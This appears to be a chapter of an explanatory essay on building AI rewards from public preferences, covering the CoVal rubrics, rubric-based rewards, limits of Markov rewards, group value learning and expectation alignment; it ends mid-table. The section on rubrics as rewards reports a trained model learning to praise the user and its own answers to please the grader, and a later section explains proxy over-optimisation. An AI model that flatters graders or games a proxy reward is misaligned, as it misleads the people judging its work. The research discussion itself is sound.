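Rankings show which reply people preferred but not why. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published the reasons that participants in the same OpenAI study had given, as *rubrics*, or lists of criteria for judging a reply. For each prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10. A positive rating meant that the reply should do what the criterion described, a negative rating meant that it should avoid doing so, and a rating further from zero meant that the participant cared more. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria, which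 no other participant saw or rated.

Language models helped clean the data by removing criteria that were unclear, irrelevant, contradictory or too subjective to apply. This left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, an average of 15.4 per prompt. If all six ready-made criteria usually remained, about nine of the 15 criteria per prompt had only one rater.

The researchers released the data in two versions. *CoVal-full* keeps all the remaining criteria, even where they conflict. For *CoVal-core*, language models and human reviewers rewrote the criteria as positive instructions, merged redundant ones and chose up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt. About 95 per cent of prompts in this version have four criteria, and the rest have two or three.

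### The fourth root

To score a reply with the full version, Hitzig and colleagues first have to establish which criteria it satisfies. Each of these contributes

$$\text{mean rating} \times \sqrt[4]{\text{number of raters}}$$

A reply's score is the sum of the contributions divided by the highest total any reply could achieve. A criterion rated 6 on average by 16 people contributes 6 × 2, or 12, while one rated 9 by its author alone contributes 9. A criterion with a negative average lowers the score of any reply that satisfies it.

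The fourth root is a compromise between using the mean rating and using the sum of all ratings. Under the mean, a criterion rated 9 by its author alone would beat one that 16 people rated 6 on average. Under the sum, it would lose by 96 to 9, and most criteria that participants wrote themselves would have almost no influence. Under the chosen rule, one person who gives her own criterion a 10 counts as much as 16 people who give a ready-made one an average of 5. This favors participants' own criteria, since people are unlikely to write down one they don't care about.

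The mean also hides disagreement. If ten of 16 people rate a criterion at 10 and the other six rate it at −10, the mean is 2.5 and the contribution is 5, the same as for one participant's own idea rated 5. If eight rate it at 10 and eight at −10, the contribution is zero, the same as if all 16 had rated it at zero.

Repetition is another problem in the full version. For a prompt about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, four of the thirteen published criteria are slightly different wordings of the same request for evidence or examples from places that have tried it, so a reply that cites pilot schemes can earn points for all four. The core version avoids this double counting by merging them into one.

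The core version's score is the share of criteria that the reply satisfies, so a reply that meets three out of four scores 0.75. Participants' ratings help determine which criteria are on the list but not how much each one counts, so a criterion rated 9 has the same weight as one rated 5.

### Predicting a person and predicting a crowd

Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on new replies to 140 of the prompts. The 982 raters were 685 people from the original study, who saw only prompts they had rated before, and 297 newcomers from 31 countries. For each prompt, they ranked the original favourite reply and two versions of it rewritten by a language model. In one version, the model added up to three of the criteria, one at a time. In the other, it made the same number of general improvements without being given the criteria.

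When two replies had different scores, individual raters preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 per cent of the time. The researchers also averaged all the raters' rankings into one crowd ranking for each prompt. The full version's scores agreed with the crowd ranking on the order of 75 per cent of the pairs, and the core version's scores agreed on 76 per cent.

The second measure is higher because averaging removes much of the disagreement between raters. Suppose that every pair of replies divides raters 70 to 30, and that the scores favour the majority's choice in 75 per cent of pairs. The scores agree with 70 per cent of raters on those pairs and with 30 per cent on the rest, so their average agreement with individuals is 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 30, or 60 per cent. Even scores that always favoured the majority's choice would reach only 70 per cent, because a single ranking cannot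 agree with both sides.

The higher figure is right for a developer who wants to know what the group prefers overall, but the lower one is a better guide for a user who wants to know whether a chatbot built on these criteria would suit her.

Both figures are also specific to these replies. On the four original replies, the full version matched the crowd on only 61% of pairs and the core version on 58%, even though participants had written the criteria while looking at those replies. Hitzig and colleagues caution against comparing the two tests because the replies differed. But the original replies had a wider range of scores, and the researchers found that larger score gaps predict preferences better, so the original test should have been easier.

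A possible explanation is that rewriting itself improves replies. If raters prefer both rewrites to the original, and the rewrites also happen to satisfy more criteria, the scores will look accurate even when the criteria aren't why raters preferred them. Comparing the two rewrites is the best way to judge what the criteria add, because both were revised the same number of times.

The results on the original replies also cast doubt on the 80 per cent agreement with the Model Spec Ranker. A language model given OpenAI's rules seems to have predicted participants' rankings better than their own criteria did. OpenAI may have measured agreement differently in the two studies, and adding up points is a crude way to combine criteria. But this result would be expected if the ranker relied partly on a general sense of what people like.

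### A diagnostic and its grader

Hitzig and colleagues present CoVal mainly as a diagnostic and research tool for audits and controlled training experiments. They stress that the criteria represent the participants' views, not OpenAI's, and that a higher score isn't always better.

It has an advantage over a reward model as a diagnostic because a developer can look up which criteria a reply failed. The researchers scored five models from the GPT-5 family, and all averaged above 50 per cent. Models that reason before answering did better than their chat versions. An internal version that more often complies with harmful requests did worst.

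One prompt came from a parent who wanted help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. The chat version of GPT-5 lost points because it did not encourage the parent to express unconditional love or provide a full script with at least three conversation starters. The reasoning version did both. Anyone who thinks a chatbot shouldn't urge parents to express unconditional love can delete that criterion and see whether the models' ranking changes, which would be impossible with a single learned score.

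The same example shows that grading can go wrong. Another criterion for this prompt required the reply to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. The chat version received the point, although its suggested wording left a blank for the parent to add the family's belief and mainly urged kindness towards everyone. A person might well have marked this criterion as failed. A further criterion required a neutral tone without personal opinions, which is hard to reconcile with a moral affirmation, even though the core version is supposed to contain only compatible criteria.

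### Rubrics as rewards

Other researchers have used rubrics directly as rewards, though their rubrics did not come from public surveys. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on medical and scientific questions. For each question, a stronger model wrote a list of weighted criteria, guided by a reference answer. A judge model checked the trained model's replies against the list.

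"Rubrics as Rewards" compares two ways of turning a list of weighted criteria into a reward. The first adds up the weights of the criteria that a reply meets and divides by the total weight, much like a CoVal score. The second gives a judge model the whole list and asks for one overall rating. The overall rating generally worked better, and the best model trained with a rubric scored up to roughly 30 per cent higher on a test of medical conversations than a model whose judge rated replies without one. A fixed sum therefore seems to lose something that a judge can take into account, but an overall rating does not show how much each criterion contributed.

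In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn each user instruction into a checklist, then trained another model on how well its replies met the items. Of the methods they compared, only this one improved results on all five tests.

Optimising for a rubric can also teach a model to please the grader. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025) reports that its model learned to open by praising the user's question and to praise its own answer, and describes a further rubric added to penalise such behaviour. Hitzig and colleagues expect similar problems if developers train on CoVal scores, such as long replies that touch on every criterion superficially. They also warn that training could amplify biased or harmful criteria.

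The favourable results come mostly from tasks where competent judges largely agree on what a good answer contains. Almost anyone would judge a medical reply worse if it omitted a dangerous drug interaction. When the question is whether a chatbot should take a side on a basic income, a rubric can make the reward easier to read, but somebody still has to decide whose criteria go into it. The medical results are no evidence that training on a divided public's criteria would produce a model the public prefers.

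### What the compatible criteria leave out

A developer who wanted a usable reward would probably start with CoVal-core, because no reply can satisfy all the conflicting criteria in the full version. On the 140 tested prompts, the two versions ranked about 90 per cent of pairs in the same order, so pruning seems to lose little. But those pairs were all variations on a reply that the crowd already liked, so they would rarely show what happens when one reply takes the side of a minority and another does not.

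In one published example of what goes missing, a manager says that women are too emotional for leadership and asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. In the full version, participants gave positive average ratings both to stating a clear moral objection and to keeping a neutral tone that doesn't scold, but neither criterion is in the core version. Under the four that remain, the chatbot should warn about legal penalties, challenge the stereotype, point out the business advantages of women in leadership and avoid encouraging job advertisements aimed at men.

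These four criteria are sensible, but they don't settle whether the chatbot should tell the manager that discrimination is wrong. A reply that does so and one that appeals only to his interests can both score 4 out of 4. The choice then depends on the rest of the reward or on how the model already tended to respond. The two conflicting criteria may be missing because others had higher ratings, not because they conflict, but their absence leaves the question open either way.

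A similar loss occurs with a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to cover only the economics unless the user asked for moral or religious commentary. Others wanted the Islamic context or a discussion of men's power over women. The core version asks for a neutral tone and a mention of gender equality but leaves out the Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant perspectives among participants.

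Removing conflicting criteria leaves the disagreement behind them unresolved. A rule could give both sides part of what they want, for example by having the chatbot stick to economics unless the user asks about fairness. To write such a rule, an editor has to know why people disagree and in which situations each side cares most. A procedure that keeps the highest-rated compatible criteria has no step for finding this out. It would be better to keep the conflicting criteria next to the core version as a list of open questions.

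### One case at a time

Neither OpenAI's rankings nor CoVal's ratings show how much of one principle people would give up for another. OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged differences in behaviour in isolation. They could support erotica, for example, without having to consider children's safety or emotional reliance on a chatbot. As in the survey of Germans and Americans, participants could also give every criterion the top rating, even though a reply that met them all might be too long for most readers.

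This leaves the trade-offs to internal reviewers and makes their decisions hard to assess. OpenAI turned down tailored political content over concerns about mass manipulation, but the survey data can't show whether this overruled the participants or matched what they would have concluded with the same information.

OpenAI could find out whether participants would still want tailored political arguments by going back to them with the proposed rule, the reviewers' objection and a few conversations showing what each version of the rule would allow. The conversations could include the father who wants to rethink his vote and a campaign that poses as thousands of such fathers. If most people still wanted tailored arguments, the company would be overruling an informed public and should give it a better explanation. If they changed their minds, the ban would have much stronger public support than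 it has now. OpenAI itself says it would need to ask people directly about a general rule and its effects to know whether the participants' answers support it.

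## What a single reward cannot express, and learning several value systems

Even if OpenAI went back to its participants and learned exactly what every one of them wanted, an engineer would still need a reward function that ranks the behaviour they asked for above everything else, and for some clear wishes no such function exists.

### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out what has to be true of preferences for this to hold. They start from preferences between *histories*, which are sequences of everything an agent observes and does, and between lotteries over histories. The reward has to be *Markov*, meaning that, like the thermostat's reward, it depends only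 on the latest step.

They prove that a suitable Markov reward and discount exist exactly when the preferences meet five conditions. The last column gives invented examples of wishes that break these conditions.

| Condition | Meaning | A wish that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Every pair of lotteries gets a judgement, even if it is indifference | "You can't compare a life with a sum of money" |
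| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | A majority cycle |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same third option, at the same odds, doesn't change which is better | "Be as fast as possible, but keep the average risk below a limit" |
| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | "No gain in speed is worth any risk of death" |
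| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same first step t to two histories multiplies the gap between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1 | "Take turns" |

The first four conditions, which come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, guarantee a utility u for each whole history. With the fifth, the utility splits into steps:

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where t · h is the history h with step t added in front. Without the fifth condition, a designer could still pay the agent at each step for the change in the utility of its entire history, but computing that payment can take a complete memory of the past.

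Each member of the public could meet all five conditions even if the group does not. In the example of a hundred people and three policies, majority votes broke Transitivity, and the partial ordering that Korinek and Balwit suggest breaks Completeness.

Even a simple preference can violate independence. Suppose the public wants a self-driving taxi to be as fast as possible, as long as its average risk is at most 5 deaths per billion trips. Route A takes 20 minutes at a risk of 5, and route B takes 10 minutes at a risk of 8, so the public prefers A. Now suppose roadworks close both routes on half of all days and force the taxi onto route C, which takes 30 minutes at a risk of 2. Using A on the other days gives an average time of 25 minutes and an average risk of 3.5, while using B gives 20 minutes and a risk of 5. The public now prefers B, because it meets the limit and is faster.

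A reward for speed and safety would have to trade risk against time at a fixed rate. That rate must be more than 3⅓ minutes per unit of risk for A to beat B alone, but less than that for B to win when the taxi also uses C. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that limits on averages can violate both Independence and Continuity. It would help to ask people whether they meant a limit on every trip, because a reward could express that with a large penalty for using route B.

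In practice the preferences usually belong to a designer, or to the public she works for, and not to the agent. She may also observe things that the agent does not. A landlord sees fuel bills and complaints, for example, while the thermostat measures only temperature. Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to this case by applying the same conditions to histories of what the designer observes. If her preferences meet those conditions, she can compute the rewards, discount them and pass the results to the agent. The reward can then depend on things the agent doesn't observe, but the agent may not be able to learn from it. If the landlord rewards the absence of complaints, the thermostat may get a reward for an action on Monday and none for the same action on Tuesday, with no way to tell the days apart.

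### Three kinds of task

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked whether any Markov reward could convey a given task in a given environment. They considered three ways of stating the task.

The designer can give a *set of acceptable policies*, all of which must earn more reward than every policy outside the set. In one of the paper's examples, a robot on a grid may move in any one direction but should never change it. The state is only the robot's current square. Suppose the robot may start anywhere, and a reward makes both "always left" and "always up" optimal. Left and up are then both optimal moves on every square, so a robot that switches between them earns just as much reward, although the task forbids it.

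She can instead give an *ordering of policies*. For example, a boiler can heat either the north or the south wing each morning, and either wing each evening. The tenants rank the two policies that give each wing one turn above the two that heat the same wing twice. Using an abstract environment with two states and two actions, Abel and colleagues prove that no Markov reward produces this kind of ordering.

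The remaining option is an *ordering of trajectories*, which ranks fixed-length sequences of states and actions. A single reward can fail to express a preference for taking turns here too, even with only one state.

### One benefit each

There are two steps. Action a benefits resident 1 and action b benefits resident 2. Society wants each of them to benefit once, so it prefers "a then b" to both "a then a" and "b then b". With a discount factor γ above 0, preferring it to "a then a" requires

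$$r(a) + \gamma r(b) > r(a) + \gamma r(a), \quad \text{so} \quad r(b) > r(a)$$

and preferring it to "b then b" requires

$$r(a) + \gamma r(b) > r(b) + \gamma r(b), \quad \text{so} \quad r(a) > r(b)$$

No reward does both, even without discounting (γ = 1). With γ = 0, the first line would require r(a) > r(a). If the designer made the two rewards equal, all four sequences would earn the same, so giving both benefits to resident 1 would be optimal.

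Like the reward, the policy needs memory. With a single state, a deterministic policy has to choose the same action twice. A policy that chooses between the two actions with equal probability at each step has only a 50% chance of giving each resident one benefit.

Including the time of day in the boiler's state isn't enough to make it take turns, because the evening reward has to be higher for whichever wing was not heated that morning. A clock would be enough only if the tenants agreed on the order in advance. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to their fifth condition. Under that condition, putting the same first step before two continuations can weaken the preference between them but cannot reverse it, and taking turns requires a reversal.

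Abel and colleagues also tested how common such failures are. In small environments, usually with four states and three actions, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and the share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. People's wishes aren't random, so this doesn't show how often a survey would run into the problem. They also provide an efficient method that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists, but it needs a list of acceptable policies, which surveys don't ask respondents for.

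### What a memory costs

The designer can fix this by adding a record of who has already benefited to the state, then giving a reward of 1 for helping somebody who has not yet benefited and 0 otherwise. "A then b" and "b then a" each have a return of 1 + γ, while the other two sequences have a return of 1. The reward is Markov again because the current state now includes the history it depends on.

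A *reward machine* builds this repair into the reward function by giving it a small memory. The function switches between a few internal states as events occur, and the reward it gives depends on the current state. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) confirms that reward machines can express the two-state version of taking turns, which Markov rewards cannot express.

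The number of values the record can take grows quickly with the number of people. If the record shows only whether each resident has benefited, it has 4 possible values for two residents, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty. If it counts benefits from 0 to 9, it has ten billion possible values for ten residents. A complete history can take even more values, since a program with ten possible actions has 10²⁰ possible sequences of twenty steps.

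A neural network can take the record as input in the form of a short list of numbers, so nobody has to store a table of that size. The network still has to learn what to do in combinations that rarely or never occur in training. A designer can shorten the record, for example by counting benefits per household or dropping anything older than a year, but each choice changes what the system treats as fair.

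Koster and colleagues gave their redistribution rule no memory of earlier rounds, so it could not have made up for a player's bad round even if voters had wanted that. This is less of a problem in chatbot training, because the reward model scores a reply as a whole and can give a higher score to one that covers both sides of an argument. The same problem arises, however, when people care about a pattern across replies, such as which political party's case usually comes first.

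### Patient and impatient residents

People who agree on what is good may still differ in how much they mind waiting for it. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows that combining such preferences creates a similar problem. In his example, a person can work or play each day. A day's play is worth 0.5 and loses half its value with each day of delay, while a day's work is worth 0.3 and loses only a tenth.

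| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the state and the sums will be the same, so the person will play again. Playing every day is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis notes that a household robot serving Alice and her husband Bob can't assume they are equally patient. If Alice's benefits follow the figures for play and Bob's follow those for work, the robot will put off helping Bob every day.

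The proof that no Markov reward avoids this starts from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If the household's preferences and each member's meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and the household is indifferent whenever all its members are, its value is a weighted sum of theirs:

$$V = w_A V_A + w_B V_B$$

Suppose a household's value is a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's values, plus a constant. Pitis adds that the household's preferences today about tomorrow should match the preferences it will have tomorrow. Each step into the future multiplies Alice's term by her discount factor γ_A, Bob's by γ_B, and the household's value by a single factor γ. With fixed weights, the preferences match only if γ_A = γ_B = γ, so Alice and Bob must be equally patient.

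The solution is to let the weights change over time. Alice and Bob each start with a weight of 1, and every day the robot multiplies each weight by that person's discount factor. On the second day, Alice's weight is 0.5 and Bob's is 0.9. Helping Alice once more before helping Bob is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3, or 2.68. Helping Bob immediately is worth 0.9 × 3, or 2.70, so the robot keeps to the plan.

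This memory adds only one number per person, and because the discount factors here are constant, a count of the days would be enough. The memory tracks how much each person's wishes count, whereas turn-taking needs a record of what each person has received.

Alice may not like the result, because after ten days her weight is about 0.001 and Bob's is 0.35, although she is as impatient for help as ever. Pitis acknowledges that the first day's preferences control all later ones, and proposes *historical discounting*, which moves the weights part of the way back to their starting values at every step. He tried this on a version of the example in which the person gradually comes to value occasional play. With a setting of 0.9, where 1 means never moving back, the best plan was to play once, work for 14 days and then play every tenth day. This plan was worth 3.105 on the first day, about 3 per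 cent less than the 3.200 from playing once and then working forever.

Someone still has to choose that setting. Pitis also leaves the household's own discount factor open and calls it a normative question. We can't determine either one by surveying Alice and Bob only about what they want today.

### Learning what values mean and how people weigh them

*Multi-objective reinforcement learning* gives an agent a separate reward for each objective and weights them later. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) uses it to learn from a whole population. The method produces a reward for each value, such as safety or comfort, and sorts people into groups that weight these values differently. It then gives each group a policy.

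Each person compares pairs of trajectories, such as two records of a firefighter at work, and says which shows more of each value and which they prefer overall. The system learns what each value means from the answers about that value. A neural network for each value assigns a reward to every step, and a Bradley-Terry model predicts people's answers from the total reward of each trajectory. The method uses the same networks for everyone because it assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means.

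The overall preferences show how people weigh the values. For group l, the reward is

$$R_l(s,a) = w_{l1}R_1(s,a) + w_{l2}R_2(s,a) + \dots$$

with positive weights that add up to one. The algorithm assigns each person to the group whose weights best reproduce her choices, then adjusts the weights and the value networks to fit the choices better, and repeats. It looks for groups that represent their members accurately but differ from each other, so that it doesn't end up with a separate group for everyone.

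A single policy network takes the state and a set of weights and learns to maximise the weighted reward. Entering a group's weights produces that group's policy. During training, the algorithm queries randomly chosen members about new trajectories, because rewards that fit old examples may be inaccurate for behaviour the policy discovers.

A companion paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026), presents a method that also learns from people's behaviour but does not use groups. One simulation involves choosing routes on a road network modelled on Shanghai's, where the values are correlated. If the quickest road were also the cheapest, for instance, a driver's choice would not show whether time or money mattered to her.

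### Two simulated societies

The researchers tested the group method only on simulated people. They simulated 15 firefighters with five different sets of weights among them, and 28 car users with 14. The firefighters' values were *professionalism* (following best practice) and *proximity* (saving lives at all costs). The car users' values were reaching the destination, safety and comfort. Each simulated person made 200 overall comparisons and 200 for each value. About 80 per cent of the trajectories came from policies that nearly maximised some simulated person's weighted reward, and the rest were random. The researchers used half of the comparisons for training and half for testing.

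The table compares the method with an existing one, PbMORL, which learns rewards for the values but doesn't look for groups. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Measure | Firefighters: new method | Firefighters: PbMORL | Car: new method | Car: PbMORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall choices reproduced | 96.8% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.0% |
| Choices about each value reproduced | 95–97% | 86–92% | 75–89% | 65–88% |
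| Largest loss from using the groups' policies | 0.17 | 1.24 | 1.52 | 1.78 |

The last row shows the largest loss for any set of weights when the learned policies replace the best known ones. The new method is clearly better for the firefighters, but for the car the two losses vary so much between runs that the difference could be due to chance. The new method usually found four groups of firefighters and four to six groups of car users. Having fewer groups than sets of weights reduced accuracy only slightly, because many of the sets led to similar choices.

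An earlier version of the method, which used no new questions during training, reproduced 91.5 per cent of the firefighters' choices, nearly as many as PbMORL, but its policies did much worse, with a largest loss of 46.7. A reward can therefore match people's choices in most comparisons and still lead to very bad behaviour when a policy maximises it.

The tests favoured the new method because all the simulated people in a society understood each value in exactly the same way, so its assumption of near-agreement was true by design. Even then, it reproduced only 75 per cent of the choices about comfort. Real people may differ in what they mean, as Keswani and colleagues' interviewees did about heavy drinking. A shared network would learn a compromise between two such meanings, and the groups' weights could not separate them again. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have tested an earlier form of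 the method on real data, but only for one-off decisions.

The proof about taking turns also applies when groups are added. Each group's reward is a weighted sum of Markov rewards, so it is Markov too. It therefore can't express a group's wish for the boiler to alternate between wings, however well the algorithm identifies the group's members. The researchers list value systems that depend on context, or that aren't weighted sums, as future work.

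### One policy for every group

Separate policies suit a car, since each owner can have the version she prefers. A town usually has one fire brigade. Suppose, in an invented case, that group 1 gives professionalism a weight of 0.8 and proximity 0.2, and that group 2 does the opposite. The brigade can choose between three policies:

| Policy | Professionalism | Proximity | Value to group 1 | Value to group 2 |
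|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the book | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Lives at all costs | 0 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Compromise | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If 60 per cent of the town belongs to group 1, going by the book has the highest average value, at 5.6 against 4.4 and 4 for the other two options. Protecting the worse-off group, as in max-min training, leads to the compromise instead.

No weighted sum of the two values selects the compromise, because the compromise always scores 4 and one of the other policies always scores at least 5. Averaging the groups' weights into one reward therefore can't produce it. The town could alternate between the first two policies from fire to fire, which gives each group 5 on average. But it would have to keep track of which policy it used at the last fire, and the arrangement would be hard to justify to a family whose house burned down when the by-the-book policy was in use.

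These comparisons also assume that the groups have equal amounts at stake. The method makes each group's weights add up to one, so it records which values each group cares about more, but not whether one group cares more than another about the issue overall.

Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo (2023), in *Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives*, let users set the weights by voting while the system runs. They simulated a crossing where one traffic light controls two roads. When they rewarded the light only for reducing stops, it learned to keep one road green and the other red permanently. Cars on the green road never stopped, and each car on the red road stopped only once.

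Korecki and colleagues then trained a separate model for each objective, such as fewer stops or shorter waits. Every five seconds, the approaching drivers vote for the objective they want applied to everyone. Each model gives the two possible signals ratings that add up to one, and the light combines the ratings using the votes. They report better overall performance on speeds, stops and waiting times.

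The voting rule can still decide which road gets the green light. Suppose 60 per cent of drivers vote for fewer stops and 40 per cent for shorter waits. The fewer-stops model scores keeping the current signal at 0.55 and switching at 0.45, while the shorter-waits model scores them at 0.1 and 0.9. Under majority voting, the signal stays as it is. If the scores are weighted by vote share, switching wins by 0.63 to 0.37.

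The proportional result also depends on the units of the rewards. The researchers convert each model's expected rewards into ratings with a formula that gives more extreme ratings when the rewards differ more. Measuring waits in seconds instead of minutes would multiply those differences by 60, push the second model's ratings close to 0 and 1, and give the same 40 per cent of drivers more influence.

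## Unachievable expectations and over-optimised approximations

Survey respondents can ask for results that no policy can deliver together. A traffic light that combines drivers' votes avoids this problem because it chooses only between signals it can show. Even when all the survey requests can be met together, the system usually maximises an approximation of what people said, which may be accurate only for behaviour like that in the survey.

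### No close passes and little delay

Suppose a city surveys residents about a self-driving shuttle that shares narrow streets with cyclists. Sixty per cent say it should never pass a cyclist closely, and 60 per cent say it should be at most 2 minutes late. The shuttle can drive in three ways:

| Policy | Close passes per trip | Delay in minutes | Total cost if a close pass costs w minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
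| Slow | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Moderate | 1 | 3 | w + 3 |
| Fast | 4 | 1 | 4w + 1 |

Only the slow policy avoids close passes, and only the fast one keeps the delay under 2 minutes, so no policy does both. Alternating between them doesn't help, because to bring the average delay down to 2 minutes, the shuttle would have to drive fast on 80 per cent of trips and would average 3.2 close passes.

This can happen even if the residents are not confused. At least 20 per cent of them must want both things, but each of the other 80 per cent may have asked for something the shuttle can do. Participants in OpenAI's study also judged each behaviour in isolation, so a conflict between two popular requests could go unnoticed.

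Choosing the policy that meets the most expectations would rule out the moderate one, which meets neither. It may still be the best compromise, depending on w, the penalty for close passes. The moderate policy beats the slow one if w + 3 < 6, or w < 3, and beats the fast one if w + 3 < 4w + 1, or w > 2/3. The survey had no question about w, so an engineer who sets it is choosing the policy herself.

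The city could fill this gap by asking residents whether they would accept one close pass per trip to save 3 minutes, and whether they would accept 2 more minutes of delay to avoid three close passes. Even if people differ in w, majority votes between these policies can't form a cycle, because nobody with a fixed w ranks the moderate policy last. The policy preferred by the person with the median w wins a majority against each of the others.

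### Mistaken beliefs about the environment

Some residents may ask for both because they misjudge what the shuttle can do. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, study how such mistakes lead to a wrong reward. In their simplest example, an agent can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The supervisor mixes them up and writes a reward that favours the switch she believes is safe, so the agent ends up in the unsafe state.

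In Mechergui and Sreedharan's framework, an *expectation* is a limit on how often the agent visits certain states, such as "never". A person accepts a reward if every policy she thinks it could produce would meet her expectations in the environment as she imagines it. The reward is *misspecified* if some optimal policy breaks one of those expectations in the real environment. They use the switches to prove that sometimes every reward the person would accept is misspecified. They conclude that the agent should try to meet her expectations instead of looking for her one "true" reward.

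The proof depends on the agent being unable to act once it reaches an end state, which means the supervisor can reward only the pressing of a switch. If she could reward arrival in the safe state, an agent that knew the wiring would press the correct switch despite her mistake. Surveys therefore have good reason to ask about results, such as close passes, rather than the means of avoiding them.

The method infers expectations by working backwards from the reward. It assumes that the agent knows the person's picture of the environment, that she expects an optimal policy, and that she has places she wants reached and places she wants avoided. Every policy that is optimal in her picture must then meet her expectations, so the places she may want avoided are those that no such policy visits, and the places she may want reached are those that every such policy visits.

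Suppose an official rewards a delivery robot for reaching a depot quickly. On her map, High Street is the quickest route, Mill Lane is slower, and a locked gate closes the path across a playground. In reality, the gate is open and the playground path is quickest, so a robot that only maximised her reward would take it. The method instead infers that she may want the robot to use High Street and avoid both Mill Lane and the playground. High Street meets all these possible expectations, so the robot takes it without asking her.

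If roadworks close High Street, no route meets all the requirements. A *linear program*, a standard technique for maximising a weighted sum under constraints, finds the policy that violates them least. The robot then asks about the requirements that policy violates, such as whether it must avoid Mill Lane. Each answer either confirms a requirement or removes it, and the program runs again. If the official rules out both Mill Lane and the playground, the program has no solution and the method stops.

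As printed, the program requires the agent to visit each goal with a frequency of at least zero, a requirement that every policy meets. A working version presumably needs a small positive minimum.

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on five kinds of grid world, in which simulated users had slightly wrong maps. It needed between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average, depending on the grid, with the most needed for a grid of 121 squares. The slowest setting took 225 seconds. An existing method that also asks questions solved none of the problems within 30 minutes.

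The new method was also compared with a simplified form of *inverse reward design*, which treats the written reward as evidence of the intended one. Inverse reward design took less than a second, but its policies broke between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. The new method is guaranteed to break none when it finds a policy. The comparison favours the new method because it could question simulated users, who always answered correctly, while inverse reward design cannot ask questions. The new method also had each user's mistaken map in full, which a designer working with real people would first have to discover.

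### From one supervisor to a population

The method is designed for one user, and Mechergui and Sreedharan treat the values of wider society as a separate problem. Members of the public don't write reward functions, so the method would have none to work backwards from. A survey would also have to measure their differing beliefs about the environment.

Combining their answers is even harder. If each of 100 residents has an independent 5 per cent chance of objecting to the robot using a particular street, the chance that at least one objects is 99.4 per cent. A robot that respected every objection would therefore be barred from almost every street. Majority votes on each street would avoid this but could repeat the shuttle's problem, where a majority supports each requirement but no policy meets them all.

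The feasibility check is easier to extend. With a list of surveyed expectations and an accurate model of its streets, a city can find out whether any policy meets all the expectations before anybody writes a reward. If no shuttle policy does, someone would still have to choose a compromise. The city could show residents the three policies and ask again. Residents who thought a punctual shuttle would not disadvantage cyclists may change their minds, but those who simply care more about punctuality will not.

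### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Even people who understand the streets perfectly will leave things out of a reward function. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares a reward function to a contract. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts have gaps because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify some facts. The parties also sometimes leave a term open until they know more. Designers of reward functions leave gaps for much the same reasons.

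In an example from earlier work, a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and later a vase stands in its path. The reward counts only boxes, so the robot knocks the vase over. A human porter rewarded only for boxes would walk around it, because she knows people would blame her and she might lose her job or have to pay for the damage. Law and custom add implied terms to her contract.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think writing all these terms into the reward is as impossible as writing a complete contract. If the boxes contain urgent medical equipment, breaking the vase may be acceptable, unless the patients consider the vase sacred. They propose systems that predict what a community would condemn in a particular situation and treat it as a penalty. Stańczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, apply the contract comparison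 to language models, whose raters judge only a limited set of situations. They also see the gaps in the objective as an opportunity for more people to help shape how a model behaves.

Predicting condemnation is a more realistic aim than writing a complete list of rules, but the predictor would still have to learn from a limited number of examples. Its predictions would be another approximation, and an optimiser could find harmful actions that the predictor wrongly scores as acceptable.

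### How a good approximation fails

*Over-optimisation* happens when the score on the proxy keeps rising while the result that people actually want gets worse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates it with a language model that can give three replies. The reward is 60 per cent true acceptability and 40 per cent a spurious score for something irrelevant. Suppose the spurious score is 1 for the rare reply and 0 for the others:

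| Reply | Share of the original model's replies | True acceptability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.36 |
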